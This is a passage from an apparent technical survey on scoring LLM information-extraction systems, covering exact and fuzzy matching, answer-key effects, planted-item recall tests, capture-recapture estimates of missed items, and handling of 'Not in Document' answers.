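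Changing the scoring rule changed both models' scores but not their average ranking. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.121 and Gemini gained 0.109, so the gap between them changed by only 0.012, and Gemini led on average under both rules. The order flipped for two of the prompts, but the margins there were 0.001 to 0.003, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. The two models were too close for this study to show whether the rule changes which one scores higher.

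The matching rule had a clearer effect on how useful the prompts looked. The figures of 0.024 and 0.005 both come from fuzzy matching. Under exact matching, the choice of prompt moved Gemini's score by 0.063, which is also the gain from adding worked examples to the basic prompt. Under fuzzy matching, adding the examples raised the score by only 0.021, so about two-thirds of the gain probably came from showing Gemini how the labels were written. The whole gain matters to a team whose database needs that exact format, but a team that only needs the right facts would pay for longer prompts and get little benefit.

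### The claim of 23.2% label noise

Exact matching rejected 3,172 of the 6,400 predictions, and fuzzy matching accepted 737 of those, or 23.2%. *Beyond Exact Match* calls this percentage the benchmark's noise rate and counts all 737 as correct answers. But a fuzzy match doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The first two rows of the next table are the paper's examples, and the scores in the other three follow from its formula.

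| Answer key | Output | Fuzzy score (80 passes) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Queen size | 100 | Yes |
| 16.9 oz | 16.9 fl oz | 83 | Yes |
| 16.9 oz | 15.9 oz | 86 | No |
| XL | L | 100 | No |
| 65 inches | 5 inches | 100 | No |

The wrong volume scores higher than the right one, so raising the threshold would reject the right one first.

The researchers inspected 50 "representative" cases by hand and found all 50 correct. If those cases were a random sample, at most about 6% of the 737 would be wrong, so most of them are probably correct. The researchers also report a kappa of 0.77 between the two rules, which they take as a sign that fuzzy matching isn't adding random noise. But fuzzy matching accepts everything that exact matching accepts, so this kappa depends only on how many predictions each rule accepted and would be 0.77 even if all 737 were wrong.

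"Label noise" is also a misleading name, since the annotator who labeled a queen-size product "Queen" made no mistake. The 23.2% mostly measures how often exact matching is too strict.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gives two examples of outputs that fail exact matching. In one, the model left the prefix "ISBN:" off a book's identification number, which is harmless. In the other, it changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", although the source did not mention a nationality. The fuzzy rule would give both outputs a score of 100.

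*ExtractBench* therefore sets a separate rule for each field. In a loan contract, the agreement's ID number must match exactly, the amount may differ by rounding, and "ABC Corp" may stand for "ABC Corporation". Such rules would fix the clothing sizes and the volumes, but someone has to write them. For short text fields, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) suggests reporting BLEU alongside an exact-match score calculated after standardising capitals, spaces and punctuation. It warns that BLEU is unreliable on values of one to five words, where it can give too much credit for a shared word and too little for a different spelling.

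### Rules that affect some systems more than others

Rankings are more likely to change when a scoring rule suits the way one system writes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact matching and 80.0% under prefix matching, which requires only the start of the strings to match. A system that scored 50% under both rules would rank above Primus-Merged under exact matching but below it under prefix matching.

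How evaluators treat unreadable answers can matter as much. In one case in the audit, the score was 100.0% when evaluators counted only the answers that the software could read, and 0.2% when they counted all answers. The audit also compared two benchmarks that ask models to rate software vulnerabilities in a standard code but follow different scoring conventions. The difference in conventions moved some of the ten models up to five places in the ranking.

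Scoring a list also requires a rule for deciding which output to compare with which item in the key. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) pairs them one to one, choosing the pairs with the greatest total word overlap, and then has a judge model grade each pair. Any unpaired output counts as wrong. *SCRIBES* (2025) also pairs items one to one, but its fuzzy score gives each pair partial credit for shared characters.

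The alternative is to compare each output with its closest item in the key, even if another output has already matched that item. Suppose the key for the fall-detection text lists the shower and the neighbours, and a model returns "detecting falls in the shower" and "shower fall detection". Both outputs count under closest-item matching, so precision is 1, whereas only one counts under one-to-one matching, which gives a precision of 0.5. Closest-item matching therefore favours systems that return the same item several times in different words.

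### Which rule agrees with people

When two scoring rules rank different systems first, human judgments can help decide which rule to use. The best evidence for short extracted items comes from keyphrases, the few words or phrases that sum up a document. Evaluators of keyphrase systems have long relied on exact matching, usually after reducing words to their stems.

Looser matching rules do not always agree better with human judgment. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (2019) found that exact matching correlated better with manual scoring than partial matching did. In *KPEval*, Wu, Yin and Chang (2023) had three annotators rate how close each system's phrases were to the reference phrases for 100 documents. Accepting a phrase that contained the reference phrase, or was part of it, agreed with these ratings slightly better than exact matching did. Two other relaxed rules did worse. BERTScore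 was second best on news but poor on computer science papers.

Embedding matching did best, but only with suitable embeddings. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings of single phrases:

| Matching rule | Computer science papers | News |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.590 | 0.684 |
| Embeddings from SpanBERT | 0.562 | 0.653 |
| Embeddings from a paraphrase model | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| The same model after training on keyphrases | 0.735 | 0.794 |

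Switching from exact matching to SpanBERT embeddings would have made the scores slightly worse. When Wu and colleagues re-scored 23 keyphrase systems with their own metrics, they concluded that earlier evaluations had underrated large language models, particularly GPT-3.5. Exact matching may have penalized these models because they more often choose their own wording.

Embeddings are a poor choice for scoring numbers, so prices, doses and dates need a numeric rule. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could tell apart texts with different numbers. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy was highest on decimals, at 0.62, and no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers.

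*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested three judge models on a task in which a model answers a question with a phrase from a passage. All three judge models' scores matched people's judgments more closely than two string-matching methods, exact matching and word-level F1, did.

An older study, *Various criteria in the evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*, compared ways of scoring extracted names, such as those of genes. Checking only where each name ended gave much the same results as a stricter competition standard that allowed several versions of a name. This supports using rough metrics, at least where the exact boundary of a name doesn't matter.

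### Damaging the extraction on purpose

All of these comparisons needed human ratings or a carefully made key. An evaluator who has neither can make the extraction worse on purpose and check whether the metric's score falls. Groß, Zentgraf and Heidrich (2026), in *Quality Metrics for LLM-Generated Asset Administration Shells*, did this for product data sheets. An Asset Administration Shell is a standard digital record of an industrial part, with properties such as its weight or operating pressure. The test worked as follows:

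1. Give a language model a data sheet and a list of property names, and ask for the values.
2. Repeat the extraction with increasing damage. The researchers raised the randomness of the model's output, used smaller models, or corrupted the prompt with typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant sentences.
3. Score every output with each metric.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the amount of damage and the score.

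Suppose a metric gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.50 at five increasing levels of damage. The score should fall at every step, but the second and third are the wrong way round. If *d* is the difference between each score's rank and the rank it should have, and *n* is the number of levels, the strength of the correlation is:

$$|\rho| = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

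The researchers used 200 products from four manufacturers and produced 6,400 records with GPT-4o-mini and two families of open models. They tested 18 metrics, covering every combination of three choices:

- whether the metric compares only property names with the list in the prompt, or also compares values with the manufacturer's record
- whether it matches text exactly, by edit distance or by embeddings
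- whether it reports precision, recall or F1

The best metric was recall of the values, with exact matching for names and embedding matching for values. Its average correlation with the damage was 0.65. Among the metrics that used only names, F1 did best. Embeddings were better than edit distance for matching names, but had no clear advantage over exact matching. The researchers searched for the similarity threshold that gave the highest correlation, which for names was at or very near 1, almost the same as exact matching.

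This makes sense because the prompt supplied the names, so a correct output only had to copy them. Similar names can also refer to different properties, as with "minimum pressure" and "maximum pressure". A looser rule works better for values, which can be correct in several forms. The metrics compared numeric values by size, with a tolerance of 1%, because embeddings handle numbers poorly. Exact matching would probably do much worse when a model has to choose its own names or descriptions, as it does for research challenges.

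Precision responded only weakly to the damage, likely in part because the damage mainly caused omissions. Without damage, GPT-4o-mini returned values for 96.8% of the requested properties, while the average over all models and conditions was 83.5%. Precision might have ranked higher if the damage had caused models to invent values. The ranking of the 18 metrics therefore depends partly on the kinds of error the researchers caused.

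#### Using the method without labels

Neither the name-based metrics nor the amount of damage requires reference values, so an evaluator could run this part of the test on documents that nobody has annotated. For example, the evaluator could replace 25%, 50% and then all of Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen's extracted challenges with random sentences from the same papers. The lists would get worse, but their similarity to the closest source sentence would rise, because a copied sentence matches itself perfectly.

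Groß and colleagues report the size of each correlation without its sign. In this example, omitting the sign would make the similarity score look like an excellent metric even though it moved in the wrong direction. Evaluators who use the method should report the sign too.

The method assumes that more damage means lower quality. Replacing good items with random sentences guarantees this, but garbling a prompt does not, and the researchers note that models could often infer the task from a badly corrupted prompt. Model size is also an imperfect guide to quality. The best results without damage came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although the study included a 70-billion-parameter one. If output quality stays the same, a good metric's score should too, but this test would penalize the metric for that. Labeling a few dozen outputs at each level of damage would show whether quality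 had fallen.

Even a metric that passes may rank different systems wrongly. The damaged versions mostly come from the same few models and follow the same output format, so the test barely checks for the biases that arise when one system copies and another paraphrases. The test also can't make up for what a metric doesn't measure. A name-based metric would give a perfect score to a record with every name right and every value wrong, and many records in the study had nearly perfect scores on these metrics.

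### Repairing the matching and the answer key

A scoring rule can be unfair to a system if it rejects correct answers because of their wording or if the answer key is missing correct answers. In *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to fix both problems with a metric called SQC-Score.

To match items, they trained small language models to grade like teachers, using 5,480 marked answers from practice university entrance exams in China and 4,460 artificial examples. The trained model pairs each extracted item with at most one item in the key that means the same. To find answers missing from the key, they use an entailment model to check every unmatched item against the source text. If an item's score *w* is above a threshold, it is added to the key with weight *w*.

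Suppose the key has three items and a model returns five. Two match the key, two more have entailment scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the last has no support. Ordinary precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.50. If the two supported items add 1.7 to both the correct answers and the key, then:

$$P = \frac{2 + 1.7}{5} = 0.74, \qquad R = \frac{2 + 1.7}{3 + 1.7} \approx 0.79, \qquad \text{SQC-Score} \approx 0.76$$

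The printed formula for recall divides by the size of the key, but it is unclear from the formula whether that size includes the additions. If it doesn't, recall here would be 3.7/3, which is more than 1.

The researchers showed annotators 800 outputs for each of three tasks and asked which metrics gave the most reasonable score. Annotators could choose more than one metric.

| Metric | Detecting events | Relations | Details of events |
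|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 34.2% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 45.2% | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| F1 | 50.0% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| SQC-Score (LLaMA-2) | 57.1% | 61.4% | 67.1% |

SQC-Score beat ordinary F1 by only four to seven percentage points, but F1 beat BERTScore by a wide margin. When an answer key exists, counting matches therefore seems much better than scoring overall text similarity.

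The paper reports each model's SQC-Score and its gain over F1, so subtracting the gain from the score gives the original F1. The specialist is a system built for the task.

| Model | Events, F1 | Events, SQC-Score | Relations, F1 | Relations, SQC-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 15.3 | 27.3 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Vicuna | 7.0 | 36.2 | 2.9 | 37.4 |
| Tulu | 7.7 | 37.0 | 4.9 | 40.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.6 | 36.9 | 4.1 | 42.3 |
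| Specialist | 68.4 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 89.4 |

For detecting events, Alpaca had the highest F1 of the four general models but the lowest SQC-Score. Switching to SQC-Score raised its result by 12 points and the others' by 28 or 29, which erased its lead. The same reversal occurred for event details, though all four models had an F1 below 1 on that task. On relations, Alpaca led the general models under both metrics. The specialist model led on every task because the gap of 50 points or more was too large for the change in scoring to close. GenRES produced a similar reversal between closed and open extraction.

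SQC-Score probably gives the fairer ranking, since annotators preferred it, but its additions to the key are imperfect. In a manual check of 200 items that the entailment model had accepted, 80% were correct. A system that produces many plausible but wrong items could therefore score higher than it should. Each system also adds only its own discoveries to its key, so the systems are scored against somewhat different keys, and none is penalized for missing an item that another system discovered.

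### Changing the reference

*References Matter* showed, by repeatedly drawing human summaries, that the ranking of systems can depend on who wrote the key even when the matching rule is fixed. The next table gives the average correlation between the rankings from two draws, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | Twelve genres (4 systems) | Very short news summaries (4 systems) |
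|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.38 agree on about 69% of the pairs of systems, and two with a correlation of 0.86 agree on about 93%. Chance would give 50%. BERTScore was steady on SummEval but not on the collection of twelve genres. However, four systems make only six pairs, so one or two swaps have a large effect.

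Every metric gave fairly stable rankings on summaries limited to 75 characters. The researchers suspect that the limit produced this stability. If so, extraction keys made of short phrases may also give more stable rankings than keys made of long descriptions. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, since a metric that always scored the longest output highest would give the same order with any reference.

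When ROUGE used the best match among several references on SummEval, it needed five to ten of them to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. The BLEUBERI tests showed that references written by models also vary in quality.

Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, provide a direct test on extraction. They extracted jobs, education and other details from résumés, and scored five set-ups on 200 of them against three keys. People wrote the first key. Claude Sonnet edited that key to make it more consistent, which gave the second, and wrote the third without seeing the other two. These are the results for three of the set-ups, out of 100:

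| Set-up | Human key | Edited key | Model-written key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 83.9 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 |

The best set-up was the same with all three keys, which supports the defenders of imperfect references. The other two set-ups swapped places on the edited key, but they were 0.4 points apart and the medium set-up's score had a confidence interval of ±0.5 points. The key had a larger effect on the apparent gain from extra reasoning, which was 0.6 points on the human key and 1.8 on the edited one, so the choice of key could change someone's decision about whether to pay for it.

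The scoring rule also lowers scores for reasons that have little to do with quality. A date with the right month and year gets only 85 points out of 100, so even a perfect extraction would score below 100. Because this affects every system, it should rarely change their order.

Johary and colleagues attribute the higher scores with the model-written key than with the human one to its more consistent labels. That is plausible, because the human annotators had followed different conventions for dates and unclear section boundaries. But language models may also read résumés in similar ways, so a key written by one model would raise the scores of others that made the same choices. A person would have to check the entries where the two keys differ to find out which explanation accounts for more of the rise.

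## Whether missed items can be found without a reference

Most scores that work without an answer key start from what a system returned, so an omission leaves nothing to score.

Suppose a paper states 20 research challenges in 11 words each. System 1 copies one of them exactly. System 2 returns 18, but replaces one word in the middle of each with a synonym.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
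| Average ROUGE-1 against the closest sentence | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average BLEU against the closest sentence | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Share of returned items that pass a direct check | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall, which needs a key | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Both similarity scores favour the system that missed nineteen challenges, and checking each item directly produces a tie.

Real models can have near-perfect precision and poor recall too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code files with a known number of security flaws. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Its precision stayed above 0.99. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this pattern "count bias" and built a set of 20,000 files to measure it.

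### Matching the source to the outputs

One remedy is to reverse the comparison by finding the most similar output for each source sentence and averaging the similarities. A missed challenge would then leave a source sentence without a good match.

The trouble is that most sentences should have no match. Suppose that the paper with twenty challenges has 400 sentences, and that a sentence missing from the output still gets a similarity of 0.15 from shared vocabulary. Copying sentences would give these averages:

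| Output | Average over source sentences |
|---|---|
| All 20 challenges | 0.19 |
| 10 of the challenges | 0.17 |
| 40 sentences, none of them a challenge | 0.24 |
| The whole paper | 1.00 |

Missing half the challenges lowers the score by only 0.02, and forty irrelevant sentences score higher than a perfect answer. Averaging over only the sentences that contain challenges would require the evaluator to find them first, which is the extraction task itself.

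### Planted items

Evaluators can instead add items to the document, so they know some of what a model should find. If they insert "Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall on the stairs" into the fall-detection text, output D becomes a correct answer, and a model that leaves it out has missed a known item.

Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the quality of information extraction*, turned this idea into a score called MINEA, short for "multiple infused needle extraction accuracy". They tested it on a company's internal healthcare documents:

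1. Choose the types of item to extract, such as people, products and laws.
2. Have a language model write short paragraphs, each about a new item that suits the document but doesn't appear in it. The model also gives each item a name, a description and keywords.
3. Insert the paragraphs at random places until they make up 10% to 30% of the text.
4. Run the extraction and calculate the share of planted items that it recovered.

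The extraction recovered 78.0% of 695 planted items. It recovered laws (94.2%), events (91.5%) and organisations (90.7%) most often, and medical conditions (63.6%), business opportunities (67.1%) and biochemical entities (67.4%) least often.

#### Recognising a planted item

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as recovery. The researchers compared several rules, including an identical name, the name appearing anywhere in the extracted data, a match on at least half of the keywords, and a judge model's verdict.

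| Type | Same name | Name anywhere | Half the keywords | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.594 | 0.884 | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Legislation | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.365 | 0.942 |
| Substance | 0.289 | 0.578 | 0.822 | 0.800 |
| Insight | 0.176 | 0.187 | 0.714 | 0.747 |

Matching by name works well for laws and people but badly for insights, which have no natural name, so Seitl and colleagues take the highest score across matching rules for each type. Choosing the rule after seeing the results can only raise the score, and the chosen rule can differ between types. Across the 463 planted items in this comparison, the share recovered works out to about 0.40 for identical names, 0.65 for names anywhere, 0.78 for the judge model and 0.80 for the best rule per type.

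A lenient rule can also hide an incomplete extraction, for example by counting an organisation as found when the model returned its name only as someone's employer and not as a separate item.

MINEA is more convincing as a way to compare models under the same rules. With a single extraction round, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.449, GPT-4 Turbo 0.594 and GPT-4o 0.717. These scores are consistent with finding 84, 111 and 134 of 187 planted items, so the differences are probably not due to chance. But MINEA doesn't count anything else a model returns, so a model could score 1 while inventing hundreds of items.

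#### Whether planted items are easier to find

Each planted item gets its own paragraph, written to introduce it, while a real research challenge may take up half a sentence in a discussion of something else or be spread over two pages. If models find planted items more easily, MINEA overestimates their recall of real ones.

Researchers have examined a similar problem in "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one fact in a long text and ask a question about it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that near-perfect scores on these tests may overstate a model's ability, partly because the answer directly follows the words the question asks about and so is easy to locate. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) cites evidence that results on artificial retrieval tasks do carry over to real data to some extent. According to *Understanding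 Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), researchers still don't understand well when such results carry over.

Planting items could also make extraction harder. If the count bias in code also occurs in documents, adding ten items to a text with five real ones could lower recall for all fifteen. *Needle Threading* (2024) found that the length of the text mattered much more than the number of planted items, but its task was to look up given keys, whereas a model that has to list everything of a certain kind must also decide when to stop. In one version of that study's task, models also found planted items more easily when they were close together.

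None of this evidence shows how large the error is for extraction. An evaluator with a few annotated documents could measure it by planting items in them and comparing recall for planted and real items. If a model found 90% of the planted items but only 60% of the real ones, its MINEA score would be a poor estimate of recall. The score could still rank systems correctly if the gap were similar for all of them.

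### Asking the model again

Seitl and colleagues also tried to reduce omissions by asking the same model to go through a document again and look for items it had not yet extracted. They report results for one document of about 12,000 characters:

| Extra rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity to the source | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Relevance (METEOR without its word-order penalty) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
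| Bias avoidance | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

"Bias avoidance" is the share of extracted items that are in the source, so a fall may mean more hallucinations. If the first pass returned 50 items and later rounds brought the total to 100, the number found in the source would rise from 28 to 42, so only 14 of the 50 new items would have support. The list would be more complete but less accurate, even though its similarity to the source rose.

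The researchers settled on three extra rounds for documents of this length because most scores stopped improving or got worse after that. Stopping there is a reasonable way to save money, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. A model that cannot recognise a certain kind of challenge will stop finding new items without ever returning one of that kind.

Separate runs of the same model can also differ. Snyk (2026), a software security company, had Claude look for flaws in the same code five times with the same prompt. Claude reported 161 distinct flaws that were not on the company's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. A single run would therefore have missed many of the reported flaws, although a flaw reported only once may be an error.

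### Estimating the total from two lists

A list made by a different extractor can reveal omissions directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, had a model list the facts in 30 consultations for which people had already written fact sheets. The model found 13 important facts, in seven consultations, that the human sheets lacked. Most were advice on when to seek further help, or symptoms the patient did not have.

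The model's lists were also longer, averaging 32.6 important facts per consultation against 24.1 on the human sheets. Thirteen omissions explain very little of that difference. The model probably split facts more finely or classed more of them as important, so an evaluator who used its list as a key might mistake differences in how the facts were divided for omissions.

Medical librarians similarly test their searches against lists that other people compiled. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested search filters on 1,456 clinical trials that earlier reviews had included. One filter retrieved 1,422 of them, for a "relative recall" of 0.98. The true recall could be lower, because the denominator leaves out any trial that all the earlier reviews missed.

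*Capture-recapture* tries to estimate how many items are missing from every list. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here, two extractors take the place of the two catches. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The second extractor found *m* of the first one's *n*₁ items. If it is equally good at finding the others, the *n*₂ items it found should be the same share of the total.

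*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives an example with two automatic searches for one kind of betting market in a sample of 2,000. A keyword search found 49 markets, a search by meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(49+1)(56+1)}{30+1} - 1 \approx 91$$

The two lists contain 75 different markets, so the estimate implies that there are about 16 more that neither search found. The 95% interval for the total is 78 to 104.

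#### Shared blind spots and false items

The formula assumes that one extractor is no more likely to find an item if the other has found it. Language models will often break this assumption, since they tend to find the same plainly worded items and miss the same obscure ones.

Suppose a document has ten easy items and ten hard ones, and each of two models finds 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones. Each model then finds ten items on average, and the lists share about 8.2. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, although the true total is 20. Together the models have found 11.8 items, so their combined recall appears to be 97% when it is 59%. If both models read a PDF conversion that has lost its tables, the estimate will also leave out everything in those tables.

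Wrong items, by contrast, raise the estimate. Suppose two independent models each find 16 of 20 real items and share 12.8 on average, which gives the correct total of 20. If each also invents four items that the other doesn't, the estimate rises to 20 × 20/12.8, or about 31. Failing to recognise two wordings of the same item also raises the estimate, because it reduces the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which counts uses of results in a computer-checked proof, recommends that researchers check a random sample of matches and report the precision of the matches alongside the estimate. Evaluators of extraction should also remove wrong items and merge duplicates before they apply the formula.

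#### Capture-recapture in document review

In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) tested the method on searches for papers relevant to scientific reviews. Five automatic searchers, one of which picked papers at random, suggested papers to a person who accepted or rejected them, which removes the problem of false items.

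The estimate uses the number of relevant papers that exactly one searcher found, *f*₁, and the number that exactly two found, *f*₂. Many papers with only one finder suggest that many more have none. In one example, the searchers had found 92 relevant papers, of which 40 had one finder and 33 had two:

$$\hat{N} = 92 + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 92 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 33} \approx 116$$

The true total was 120. When some items are harder to find than others, this formula estimates a minimum for the total. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the formula to catalogues of Gregorian chant, notes that the resulting coverage estimate is therefore a maximum.

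Bron and colleagues ran 30 simulations on each of 94 collections. When the search stopped as soon as estimated recall reached 95%, true recall averaged 84% and reached 95% in only 10% of runs. A more cautious rule, which used the upper end of the confidence interval for the total, raised average recall to 95.9%, but 30% of runs still fell short of 95%.

Stopping after 200 irrelevant papers in a row, a much simpler rule, did better for about the same amount of reading when paired with a more efficient search method. It reached 95% recall in 89% of runs, but it doesn't estimate how many papers are missing.

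The choice of statistical model can also change the estimated number of missed items. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers estimated the number of missing articles in two ways. The estimates were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

Researchers have begun applying the method to language-model output. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a system called VSAT that uses it to estimate how complete a model's security audits are. For extraction, a low recall estimate is a useful warning that items are missing, but a high estimate is weak evidence that few are.

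### Reading a sample of what was left out

People can avoid shared blind spots by checking text from which the system extracted nothing. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes an equivalent method for document searches, in which people judge random samples of both retrieved and unretrieved documents.

Suppose a system has found 900 real challenges in a set of papers, leaving 39,000 sentences unused. People read a random sample of 400 of those sentences, with enough context to understand them, and find four that state a missed challenge. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 390 missed challenges in the 39,000 sentences, so estimated recall is 900/(900 + 390), or 0.70.

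The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.89, because the estimate rests on only four discoveries. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) describes the same problem in legal document searches, where even samples of 2,400 may give only a coarse estimate of recall. Reading whole papers, as in Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen's sample of 45, finds more missed items per hour if such items are rare, but the uncertainty then depends mostly on the number of papers.

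### Empty fields and "Not in Document"

When a task has fixed fields, an empty field may be an omission, or it may be correct because the document doesn't contain the value. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), on biomedical papers, defines completeness for a group of fields as the share of studies with at least one of them filled, and warns that a single easy field can inflate it. Wrong values would also raise this rate.

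Dividing by all documents, including those that don't contain the value, can make recall look too low. *An automated domain-independent text reading, interpreting and extracting approach* (2021) therefore measures recall on 50 randomly chosen articles that a person confirmed contain the value.

#### Scoring omissions with a key

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, scored both kinds of error on 90 papers about intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. They paired each extracted record with at most one record in a human-made key, then calculated three rates:

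- the *completeness rate*, *C*, is the share of filled fields in the key that the model also filled
- the *factual rate*, *F*, is the share of fields filled by the model that are also filled in the key
- the *similarity score*, *S*, is the average agreement between values where both fields are filled

Every filled field in an unmatched key record counts as an omission, and every filled field in an unmatched extracted record counts as unsupported. The combined score is:

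$$E = \frac{2\,S F C}{S F + C}$$

Suppose the key has ten filled fields and the model fills eight, seven of which are among those ten. If the seven values agree at 0.9 on average, then *C* is 0.70, *F* is 0.875 and *E* is about 0.74. The best average score in the study was only 0.577.

This scheme counts a wrong value as fully complete and penalizes it only through *S*. The researchers also set no minimum similarity for pairing two records, so a record about the wrong experiment can raise the completeness rate. The rate is therefore best read together with *S*.

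*LitCurate* (2026) treats a wrong value as a missed one. It also shows why evaluators should report missing records separately from missing fields. Its best model recovered 89.1% of 220 records about minerals deep in the Earth, with a field recall of 99.4%. The field recall can't include the fields of the missing records, or it would be below 90%. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that about one record in nine was missing.

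*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge notes, accounts for both wrong and missed items in one score by dividing the number of correct items by the total of correct, wrong and missed items. Eight correct, one wrong and one missed would give 0.80.

#### Scoring a statement of absence

In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) asked models to describe 21 characteristics of digital twins (software copies of physical systems) from five research papers. A model had to answer "Not in Document" if a paper had no information about a characteristic. A judge model with access to the full paper gave this answer 5 points if it was right and 1 if it was wrong.

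A "Not in Document" answer is harder for the judge to check than an extracted item, because confirming it requires searching the whole paper. Proving it wrong takes only one passage that contains the item.

The three researchers therefore also compared the models' answers with their own. They independently marked which characteristics each paper contained, and the majority view became the answer key. A model's accuracy was the share of the 21 characteristics for which its answer matched the key on presence or absence. This measure detects omissions, but any text a model gives counts as "present", so a model gets full credit for inventing a description of a characteristic that the paper does contain.

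Fiter and colleagues gave the models only selected passages for each group of characteristics, instead of the whole paper. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.5%, and the larger models often answered "Not in Document" when the information was there. On one paper, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 41.7%.

The next step was to turn the descriptions into a formal model that software could check for errors. For the same paper and language model, the share of first attempts that passed this check rose from 28% to 88%. The share rose because so many characteristics were missing that the formal model had fewer parts that could contain errors.
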